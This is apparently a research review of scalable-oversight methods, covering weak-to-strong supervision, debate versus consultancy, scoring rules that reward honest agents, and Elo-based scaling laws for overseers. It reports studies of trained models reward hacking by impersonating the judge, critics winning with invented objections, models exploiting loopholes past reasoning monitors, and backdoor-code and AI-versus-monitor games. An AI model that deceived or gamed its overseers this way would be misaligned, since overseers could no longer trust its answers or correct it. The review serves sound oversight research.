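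Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, avoid that omission by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score. They trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of the supervisor's labels was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. The network was trained using correct answers to MMLU questions, but all of the student's labels came from the supervisor.

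PGR depends heavily on the starting point used to measure it, as results on five multiple-choice benchmarks show. The supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 52.6%, and the untrained 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4%. The student reached 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% on trusted ones and 87.0% on true ones. By the usual formula, random weak labels give a PGR of 0.97, the same as the agents' best result, but the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.78. Measured from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's, recovery is 87% with random weak labels and 101% with trusted ones.

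Even this stricter measure can overstate what supervision contributes. In one comparison, Qwen3-0.6B was both supervisor and student. Training on a random selection of its own labels raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 59.2%, which was 71% of the gain from true labels. Its own labels contained no information the model didn't already have, so the training probably just made it better at using its knowledge in this format.

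The clearest effect of better supervision was in another model family, OLMo2. When the 1-billion-parameter model supervised the 13-billion-parameter model, training on randomly chosen weak labels recovered only 12% of the gain from true labels, while training on trusted ones recovered 96%. Both models and the number of labels stayed the same, so the difference came from choosing better labels. As in Lang and colleagues' method, however, choosing them relied on true answers from another dataset.

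### Better supervision or better maths?

Some recent methods no longer use the weak model to provide labels. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a critic, because its labels and final judgments may be unreliable on complex tasks. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses wrong answers to maths problems from Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini classified each mistake and wrote a critique of it. CritICL adds a few of these examples to a larger model's prompt, chosen to match the mistakes that model is likely to make. It does not train the larger model, and the paper reports accuracy rather than PGR.

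The CritICL ablations compare several kinds of examples in the prompt of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 56.8% with five correct solutions, 57.3% with the small models' wrong answers but no critiques, 57.8% with the critiques but shuffled labels for the type of mistake, and 59.9% with CritICL. Most of the gain therefore comes from matching critiques to likely mistakes rather than from a longer prompt.

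These ablations don't show how much of the gain came from the weak models, because known answers determined which solutions were wrong and a third model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the critiques. But another experiment suggests that the weak models' particular mistakes matter. On three benchmarks, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 68.8% with ordinary examples, 70.3% with mistakes from small Llama models and 71.6% with mistakes from small Qwen models. Small models' errors seem to help predict where a larger model from the same family will go wrong.

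That information is useful, but a capability-only baseline did nearly as well. The large model averaged 52.9% on five benchmarks when it answered each question five times and the most common answer was used, compared with 53.2% for CritICL. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041) but only 0.3 points. CritICL's main advantage over voting was that it needed one answer per question instead of five.

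## Does judge accuracy under debate measure the protocol or the debaters?

Judge accuracy under debate measures both the protocol and the debaters. If the same models argue before the same judge in debate and in consultancy, a difference in accuracy comes from the protocol. But the level of accuracy also depends on how well the debaters argue, how able the judge is and what the judge can see.

Debate experiments differ most in what puts the judge at a disadvantage. In some, the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In others, everyone sees the same question, but the judge is a weaker model or a layperson. Debate has done much better in the first kind than in the second.

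### Judges who cannot read the story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about stories from QuALITY. The experts who argued had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. The judge almost always began close to 50-50 between the two answers. People argued in some sessions and GPT-4 in others, but all the judges were human.

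Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question, with language models as the experts and both people and models as judges. They capped transcripts at 900 words in both debate and consultancy, so judges read about the same amount in each.

| Experiment | Experts | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
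| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points with human experts (p = 0.04) but had no advantage with GPT-4. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled experts make debate work better and consultancy work worse, which is plausible but only weakly supported by their data. Debate's lead differed by 12 points between human experts and GPT-4, and the standard error of that difference, estimated from the number of sessions, is about 8 points. They also added the consultancy and GPT-4 sessions partway through the project, so the conditions did not have the same mix of participants.

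Khan and colleagues tested the same idea with more data. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. A debater's persuasiveness is how often the judge picks its answer, which can be measured without knowing the right answers. More persuasive debaters led to higher judge accuracy, but more persuasive consultants led to lower accuracy.

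This is the best evidence in these experiments that judge accuracy measures more than the experts' ability. If it measured only ability, it would have risen under both protocols. Instead, the protocol determined whether better arguments helped or hurt the judge. However, the strongest predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was its underlying language model, so a laboratory could still raise its debate score by switching to a better model.

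Stronger judges also did better. GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo at every level of debater strength, and people were more accurate than model judges under every protocol.

The large gains over the unaided judge are harder to interpret because debate gives the judge verified quotations from a story the judge has not read. An unaided judge can do little but guess, so part of the rise from 48% to 76% must come from the quotations. Debate was also a poor substitute for reading the story on these questions, since a model judge that read all of it scored 92.5%.

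### Judges who see the same question

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results hold when the judge lacks ability instead of information. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included maths, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

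Debate beat random consultancy on every task. Against a judge answering alone, the results depended on what the judge could see. With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma, the weakest. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the four judges split:

- Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference (p = 0.1).
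- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, did worse.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the judges closest to the case scalable oversight is meant for, because they are weaker than the debaters but can follow their arguments. Debate helped these judges little or not at all.

Debater strength also mattered less. Stronger debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy on the hidden-article tasks, but there was little trend on the others, where the judge can see the whole question and depends less on what the debaters choose to reveal. Judge accuracy did not improve when debaters chose the best of four arguments, or when they argued for three rounds instead of one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the steep rise in accuracy with persuasiveness on QuALITY does not carry over well to other tasks.

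Experiments from 2026 mostly leave this picture unchanged, with one important addition. Elasky and colleagues used coding problems and visual logic puzzles, hid nothing from the judge, and compared debate with a harder baseline, open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for the three pairs of models where it helped. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

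In those three pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within three points of the critic's own, so a rule that adopted the critic's verdict would have scored about as well as the judge. The judge learned what the critic knew through the debate but added little to the score. The judges usually checked the critic's claims, which could matter a great deal with a dishonest critic, but the experiment did not test that case because these critics were free to say whether they thought the answer was right.

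*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for debate. The team collected 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
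| Judge reads both experts' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Experts discuss and may change their minds | 62.1% |
| Always side with the better expert | 64.6% |

With debate, judges scored two and a half times as high as the unaided judge, but choosing between the two experts at random would have scored 50%. The gain came from the experts narrowing the choice to two answers, one of them right, and the average score gives no evidence that the judges could tell which one it was.

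The judges also did better when the experts argued separately than when they rebutted each other. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that a single critique produced the whole gain, with no benefit from rebuttals. The useful part of the protocol seems to be hearing an independent second opinion, with rebuttals adding little, at least when the models haven't been trained to debate.

People may use debates better than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges answered a question with two possible answers about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a different group's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Among models that judged without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but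 Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The human result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The debate group's accuracy happened to start below 50%, and on two-way questions it would tend to rise towards 50% even if judges changed their answers at random. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which gives the nine-point difference in final accuracy a 95% interval from about −6 to 24 points.

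### What a judge can score by believing everything

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong score for a protocol, whatever the results. Their example is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the judge believes whatever answer the model picks. This judge would be right over 90% of the time on their maths problems, and few real protocols could match that with a weak judge. But the score depends entirely on the model choosing to tell the truth, and the judge would never notice if the model stopped.

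Some real protocols come close to this. Kenton and colleagues included open consultancy, where the consultant argued for the answer it thought was right. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-article questions, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where a second model opposed the chosen answer, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices. But open consultancy still had higher overall accuracy on the hidden-article tasks, because there were so few wrong choices to spot. Choosing a protocol by judge accuracy would therefore have favored open consultancy on these tasks, even though its judges were worse at catching the model's errors.

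The method that Jiang and colleagues recommend comes even closer to measuring the experts. When the two experts agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the 62.1% score reflects the experts' performance rather than the judge's oversight. The method is still a sensible way to get answers from honest experts, and Jiang and colleagues say that they assume honesty.

Random consultancy avoids this problem because the experimenter assigns the sides, but it is a weak baseline for debate, as Kenton and colleagues also say. Debate can score higher merely because the judge always hears an argument for the right answer, whereas under random consultancy the judge hears only the wrong side on half the questions.

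### Scoring the agent instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure what the protocol rewards. Suppose an AI agent wants the judge to accept its answer. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, with the agent arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Let t be the probability the judge gives the true answer after the agent argues for it, and f the probability the judge gives the false answer after the agent argues for that. The agent score difference is

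ASD = log t − log f

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive ASD means an agent does better by telling the truth than by lying. The two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add up to 1.

ASD correctly gives OpenTrust a score of 0, because its judge believes the agent completely in both runs, making t and f both 1. A more capable or more honest model would not change this score, because the experimenter chooses what the agent argues for. ASD also gives the unaided judge a meaningful score. That judge rewards whichever answer it already believed, much as training on fixed labels rewards a model for matching them.

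The break with judge accuracy is smaller than it looks. The log formula goes to infinity when a probability reaches 0, so for their experiment Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score, a squared-error measure. Multiplying out the formula they give for it leaves

ASD (Brier version) = 2(t − f)

Now take a judge in random consultancy. On half the questions the agent argues for the truth, and the judge gives the truth probability t. On the other half the agent argues for the falsehood, and the truth gets 1 − f. The average is

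½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f) = ½ + ASD/4

So this version of ASD ranks protocols in the same order as the judge's average confidence in the truth, as long as the experimenter assigns each answer half the time. The log version can rank them differently. The average confidence is 0.55 both when t = 0.9 and f = 0.8 and when t = 0.2 and f = 0.1, but the log ASD is 0.12 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

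The objection to judge accuracy is therefore strongest where the agent picks its own side, as in OpenTrust and open consultancy. Where experimenters assigned the sides, as in the main comparisons by Khan and colleagues, accuracy already captured most of what ASD captures. ASD mainly helps interpret the result there. Random consultancy's low score is fair if the question is whether a liar would do as well as an honest agent.

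### Does honesty pay more as agents improve?

A protocol that rewards honesty today might stop doing so with stronger agents. To look for such a trend, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define an expected agent score, which is meant to reflect how good the agent is at winning the judge over:

EAS = q log t + (1 − q) log f

Here q is the probability that the agent argues for the true answer. It can be fixed at one half, or it can rise with ASD, assuming that an agent favours whichever side scores better. Plotting ASD against EAS for several agents is then a capability-correlation test like the one Ren and colleagues ran on benchmarks, except that it measures capability by persuasive success instead of general benchmark scores. A positive slope is desirable here, because it means stronger agents have more incentive to be honest.

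The trial used 100 grade-school maths problems with invented wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The trial included debate, consultancy and a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one agent's argument and can't ask questions.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) | Slope of ASD against EAS |
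|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | None |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −7.2 to 6.8 |

Debate ranked first, and its ASD rose with agent strength. Consultancy ranked last by a margin far too large to be chance. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since Propaganda did much better without any conversation. But the consultants were also told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the Propaganda agents had the same prompt as the debaters, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

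Debate's lead over the unaided judge is much less certain. By the conversion above, the judge's average confidence in the truth was about 81% alone and 85% or 86% after a simultaneous debate. With 100 questions, each average has a standard error of up to four points. Using the same questions for both will have cancelled some of the noise, but a lead this small with one judge on one easy dataset shows little about debate in general. The debate average is also below the 90% or more that OpenTrust would score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

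The slopes deserve even less weight. Each is based on five agents, three of which are variants or close relatives of the other two. The four versions of consultancy differ only in the number of turns and who speaks first, yet their slopes range from −7.2 to 6.8. Propaganda's slope is also positive and much steeper than debate's, so a rise with agent strength is not unique to debate.

Another problem with the plot is that both axes depend on t alone in a simultaneous debate between copies of the same model, because both runs give the judge the same transcript and f is always 1 − t. Suppose q follows ASD in the simplest way the paper allows, which makes q equal to t. In the log version, if the judge assigns the truth a probability of 0.8, ASD is 1.39 and EAS is −0.50. At 0.9, they are 2.20 and −0.33. Anything that makes the judge more confident in the truth, including an easier question, moves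 a point up and to the right. A capability score from other benchmarks would be a fairer horizontal axis.

### Do models told to lie resemble models that want to?

ASD removes the agent's choice of side, but f still depends on how well the agent lies. In all of these experiments, the agent lies because it was asked to. If current models are bad at lying on request, f will be too low and the protocol will look better than it is.

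In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human judges believed honest GPT-4 consultants 74% of the time and lying ones only 13% of the time. They believed lying human consultants 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, which implies that they believed about 88% of the honest ones if half the consultants were honest. If these shares are treated as probabilities, the log ASD of consultancy was about 1.74 with GPT-4 and 0.79 with people. The protocol and the questions were of the same kind, but the score was less than half as high with people because they were better liars.

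Selection pressure can also make models better at arguing for false answers. Khan and colleagues found that choosing the most persuasive arguments helped lying consultants more than honest ones. They suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for the truth, so they have more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can simulate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. Nobody knows how wrong that assumption is for a model with its own reasons to deceive, which might lie selectively, prepare its story in advance or avoid questions where it could be caught. One response is to bound the chance of accepting a false claim under any strategy, rather than average over the lies the experimenter happened to collect. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) do this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive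 Proof*, though only for tasks with checks of known reliability.

### When the debaters train against the judge

Another response is to let training find the winning strategy, honest or not. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In debate, the same model also played a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results.

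The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether its answers were right. Under debate, the verdicts remained a useful signal of correctness for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

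Debate's peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% for the rival protocol. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. This resembles PGR but starts from the rival protocol's score instead of the weak supervisor's. Both protocols used the same model and judge, so a more capable model can't explain the difference.

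Slower training might explain some of the difference. Debate used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so it had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Running the baseline at the lower rate would test this. The objection applies less to a second comparison, in which the experimenters weakened the judge by removing its reasoning. The judge stayed more reliable when the solver could answer the critic than when it saw the critique alone.

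The result also depended on the rules. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They also tested instructed lying by telling the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak under each protocol. They describe this as a mild test. The instruction is also a weak stand-in for a settled aim of deceiving, which a model might not give up so easily. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead invented errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them.

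In a similar experiment that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The solver's accuracy rose there too, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the judge was becoming less reliable.

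## When is it a fault for oversight to improve with capability?

Ren and colleagues treat a high capability correlation as a warning about a safety metric, while Kenton and colleagues want judges to become more accurate as AI becomes more capable. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation can be a good reason to distrust an advertised score without being a good reason to stop working on oversight. For oversight, the correlation matters less than whether overseers improve as fast as the models they oversee.

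### The case against metrics that rise with scale

Ren and colleagues argue that if a benchmark measures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, future models will probably have more of that property anyway. Researchers would then do more good by working on problems that larger models will still have.

Ren and colleagues argue that developers can advertise any safety score that rises with scale. One example comes from the BBQ questions whose text gives enough information to answer them. BBQ's creators included these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, and scores on them have a capability correlation of 76.8%. But according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported these scores as a safety metric.

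The worry about advertising also applies to judge accuracy, because a developer could switch to a better judge and present the higher accuracy as progress in oversight.

The argument about priorities is less convincing for oversight. Ren and colleagues do not consider a correlation with capability bad in itself, and they propose judging a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale, because researchers could then turn to other problems. adamk and colleagues even call it ideal to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. By this standard, a protocol whose judges improve along with the models would be a success. Whether the judges would improve enough without further research remains open.

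For many properties, models have to meet a fixed standard. For example, once models stop repeating a common misconception, later models only have to do as well. But an overseer's task gets harder with every new model it has to judge, so its accuracy on a fixed set of questions can rise while its oversight of the newest models gets worse.

### What a high correlation can miss

The argument about priorities also assumes that the benchmark captures the safety property. adamk and colleagues concede that a high correlation with capability may only mean that a benchmark fails to capture the property and the ways it could diverge from capability. Ren and colleagues similarly write that if the rare cases that worry alignment researchers persist in more capable models, current benchmarks of human preference fail to capture them.

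The worrying case for oversight is a capable model that tries to mislead its overseer. A judge could get better at spotting honest mistakes and remain just as easy to deceive. If the test contained only honest mistakes, the judge's score would rise with capability without revealing this weakness.

Results from Wang and colleagues illustrate how one score can hide such a split. Across twenty models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records flagged and the share of harmless records cleared, and the share of harmless records cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. More capable models were usually better overseers overall, but not reliably better at avoiding false alarms.

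Benchmarks of the same safety concept may also rank models differently. Desai and colleagues found that such benchmarks did not produce consistently similar rankings, whereas benchmarks of the same capability concept did. They do not take this as evidence of poor construction, since a safety concept may have several dimensions. Scores on one benchmark may therefore rise with scale while other dimensions of the concept do not improve.

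A metric's correlation with capability can also change as models improve. adamk and colleagues report that TruthfulQA scores seemed less correlated with capability among weaker models than they are now, and they expect the same change for sycophancy.

### Separate ratings for overseers and overseen models

Researchers can measure whether overseers keep pace with the models they oversee. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting past it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen model. Separate ratings allow for a model that is good at catching deception but poor at deceiving.

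Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If O is the overseer's rating and M the overseen model's, the formula is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O)/400))

A player who is 400 points behind therefore has odds of 1 to 10.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They expected the relationship to have three phases. Ratings would be flat for models too weak to play the game properly, rise in roughly a straight line for more capable models, and flatten again once play couldn't get any better. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game that has a perfect strategy. For the oversight games, they decided how many of the phases to fit using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

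The slope of the rising part shows how much general ability helps. At a slope of 1, a 100-point gain in general Elo raises Elo in the game by 100 points, and at a slope of 0 it has no effect.

### What the protocol contributes

Suppose both players are on the rising part of their lines. Let g be the overseer's general Elo above some reference level, and let Δ be the overseen model's lead in general Elo. The overseer's slope is m_O and the overseen model's is m_M. The game may also have a built-in advantage b, which is the overseer's lead in the game when both players are at the reference level. The difference between their ratings in the game is then

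O − M = b + (m_O − m_M) × g − m_M × Δ

In the null case, neither side has a built-in advantage and both slopes are 1. An overseer 400 points behind in general Elo is also 400 points behind in the game, so it wins 1/(1 + 10) = 9.1% of the time. With a built-in advantage of 200 points, the same overseer is 200 points behind in the game and wins 1/(1 + 10^0.5) = 24% of the time.

The table adds two invented cases with unequal slopes. The overseer starts at the reference level, 400 points behind the other player. In the last column, both players have gained 400 points of general Elo, so the gap between them is unchanged.

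| Case | Built-in advantage | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Overseer wins at first | Overseer wins later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Game favours the overseer | 200 | 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Overseer improves faster | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 24% | 50% |
| Overseen model improves faster | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.1% | 3.1% |

In all four cases, the overseer's rating rises steadily with its general Elo, so the rating's capability correlation is exactly 1, whether the overseer is catching up or falling behind. The protocol's contribution is the built-in advantage and the difference between the slopes, which determines whether the overseer gains or loses ground as both players improve.

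The overseen model's slope also matters by itself, because it determines how much a given gap in general Elo lowers the overseer's chance of winning. If both slopes were 0.5, a gap of 400 points in general Elo would put the overseer only 200 points behind in the game, with a 24% chance of winning. A low slope would be especially valuable for human overseers, who do not improve with each generation of models. In the null case, if the overseen model gained another 400 points and the overseer gained none, the overseer's chance of winning would fall from 9.1% to 1%.

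### The slopes in four games

Engels and colleagues used 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them, so the villagers are the overseers. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters together count as the overseen model. Backdoor Code is a code-auditing game, and Wargames is a role-played contest between an AI system and its monitor. One model was missing from Debate and another from Wargames.

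| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Positive, and the steeper of the two | Positive |
| Debate, on TruthfulQA | Positive | Near zero |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Wargames | Positive | Near zero |

In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters made little difference. In code auditing, by contrast, greater general ability helped the overseen model far more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should start out in the overseer's favour, and that greater general ability should help the overseer a lot and the overseen model only a little.

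Engels and colleagues infer from the debate result that correct judging depends mainly on the judge's general intelligence. Ren and colleagues could cite the result in support of their own view, since they suspect something similar of oversight scores in general. The result makes it harder to credit the protocol for a judge's high accuracy, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants a protocol to hold up against stronger debaters.

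Stronger models may be better at deceiving a judge even though the slope in Debate is flat. One debater always argues for the right answer, so greater skill helps both sides, and the two effects may cancel out. That would still be to the protocol's credit, since debate is supposed to set a model's skill against itself. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and, with more noise, on a set of logic questions. On BoolQ, both slopes were mostly flat, so better judges had little advantage.

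Backdoor Code shows why the slopes and the built-in advantage need to be read together. The game favoured the overseers so strongly that even the strongest overseen models won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers, but that advantage would eventually disappear if the slopes continued. The steep slope may also reflect programming skill more than deception, because stronger models produced valid entries more often, but their valid entries were no more likely to escape detection.

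### Oversight in several steps

One proposal for closing a large capability gap is to do it in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' success rates to get the overall rate.

In the null case, nesting lowers the overseer's chance of success. If two steps of 200 points replace a single step of 400, the overseer wins each with a probability of 24%, and the chance of winning both is 5.8%, compared with 9.1% for the single step. If the overseer has a built-in advantage of 400 points, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, while the two smaller steps each succeed 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. When both slopes are 1, nesting can help only if the game already favours the overseer.

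For a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate a nested success rate of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Wargames has a low rate despite its favourable slopes because the overseen model won so often to begin with, and a favourable difference in slopes can take a long time to make up for that.

Debate's lead over the other games is partly due to its format. A judge who flips a coin between two answers is right half the time, so Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. The Elo formula has no floor at the success rate of random play. In Mafia, villagers who chose at random whom to eliminate would win about 47% of games if play began at night and 38% if it began by day. The 13.5% estimate for Mafia is well below both figures, so it describes how these models would be expected to play, not the best that overseers could do.

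All four estimates are also extrapolations to a gap of 400 Elo points. The models' general Elo ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap in the experiment was 274. Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, with models much weaker than those of late 2026. The games are simple as well. Debate used only 20 questions from each dataset. In Wargames, players described plans instead of carrying them out, and another language model decided who won.

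Chatbot Arena is a questionable measure of general capability, because people may vote for a model whose style they like. Engels and colleagues suggest this could explain some outliers in the counting game. Ren and colleagues classed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark and found that its capability correlation was 62.1%, slightly below the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Noise in the general Elo ratings would make both slopes in any game look flatter by about the same proportion, so it can't easily explain why the judges' slope was positive and the debaters' was near zero.

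### Does oversight keep pace outside these games?

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning to detect whether the model was exploiting a loophole in a maths task. Larger monitors did better, but one with 72 billion parameters was not significantly better than one with 14 billion. Stronger models were harder to catch. This resembles an overseer approaching its plateau while the overseen model continues to improve, although the experiment had only three sizes of monitor and eight overseen models.

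Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a favourable trend with a different kind of overseer. During preference labelling, a lie detector reads the model's internal activations and sends suspicious responses to an expensive, trusted labeller. The rest go to a cheap labeller that is easier to fool. The effect of scale was not obvious in advance, because larger models give the detector a clearer signal but may also be better at exploiting a flawed reward.

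With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. If we count every other outcome as a win for the overseer, this is an improvement of about 200 Elo points. The detector has an advantage over a separate judge because it uses the overseen model's own internal representations, which improve as the model grows.

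The detector worked much worse when its training data came from a different source. At a setting that caught 90% of deceptive responses, a detector trained on the same dataset wrongly flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest responses. Detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 43% and 67%. Reviewing so many honest responses would defeat the purpose of the method, which is to save the trusted labeller's time.

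The gap in general capability between a model and its judge may also be a poor guide to how much a protocol helps. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen3.5 model solved 8.5 percentage points more coding problems than its judge, and the larger gpt-oss model solved 8.7 points more. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0 points for the Qwen pair but by only 1.4 for the gpt-oss pair, which was not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. The critic's lead over the judge at recognising wrong answers predicted where debate would help, but the judge's capability did not, nor did the difference between the critic's ability to solve problems and its ability to check answers. The experiment's five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

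Many experiments can measure only one of the two slopes. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used the same debater throughout and varied only the judge. Its results bear on whether better judges benefit more from debate, but can't show whether those judges would keep pace with better debaters.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures keeping pace by effort instead of wins. The effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety standard is

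effort = a × N^α

where N is the model's size or another measure of capability. If the budget for safety work grows in proportion to N, the work becomes relatively cheaper when α is below 1 and eventually unaffordable when it is above 1. In a preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. It was 0.89 for sycophancy, but with too much uncertainty to say which side of 1 the true value was on. These results are about correcting models through fine-tuning, not overseeing them, but researchers could measure the cost of oversight in the same way.

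Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of several such terms, estimates of α from small models are too low. Suppose the effort is 10 × N^0.5 + 0.1 × N^1.5, with N = 1 for the smallest model. The local value of α is about 0.51 for that model, 1.0 for a model 100 times as large and 1.49 for one 10,000 times as large. A researcher who tested only small models would conclude that scale was solving the problem. In Canale's pilot, the local values for false answers and risky dispositions rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. It is therefore risky to stop working on a safety problem just because it has become easier with scale so far.

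## What would an oversight metric decorrelated from capability look like?

An oversight metric decorrelated from capability would probably measure the share of a model's errors that the overseer catches, rather than how often the overseer reaches the right answer. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so even an overseer that accepts every answer becomes more accurate. The share of errors caught does not rise automatically, and it may fall if the remaining errors are subtler.

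There is no standard oversight metric that is decorrelated from capability. But researchers have tried to separate other properties, such as calibration and honesty, from capability. Anyone building an oversight metric could copy their designs and avoid some of their mistakes.

### Taking accuracy out of the Brier score

When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Researchers often use it to measure calibration, but when Ren and colleagues compared chat models on MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A narrower measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

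The Brier score tracks accuracy because it has two parts. Suppose a model states confidence c in a group of answers, and a share p of them are right. The expected score for that group is

Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

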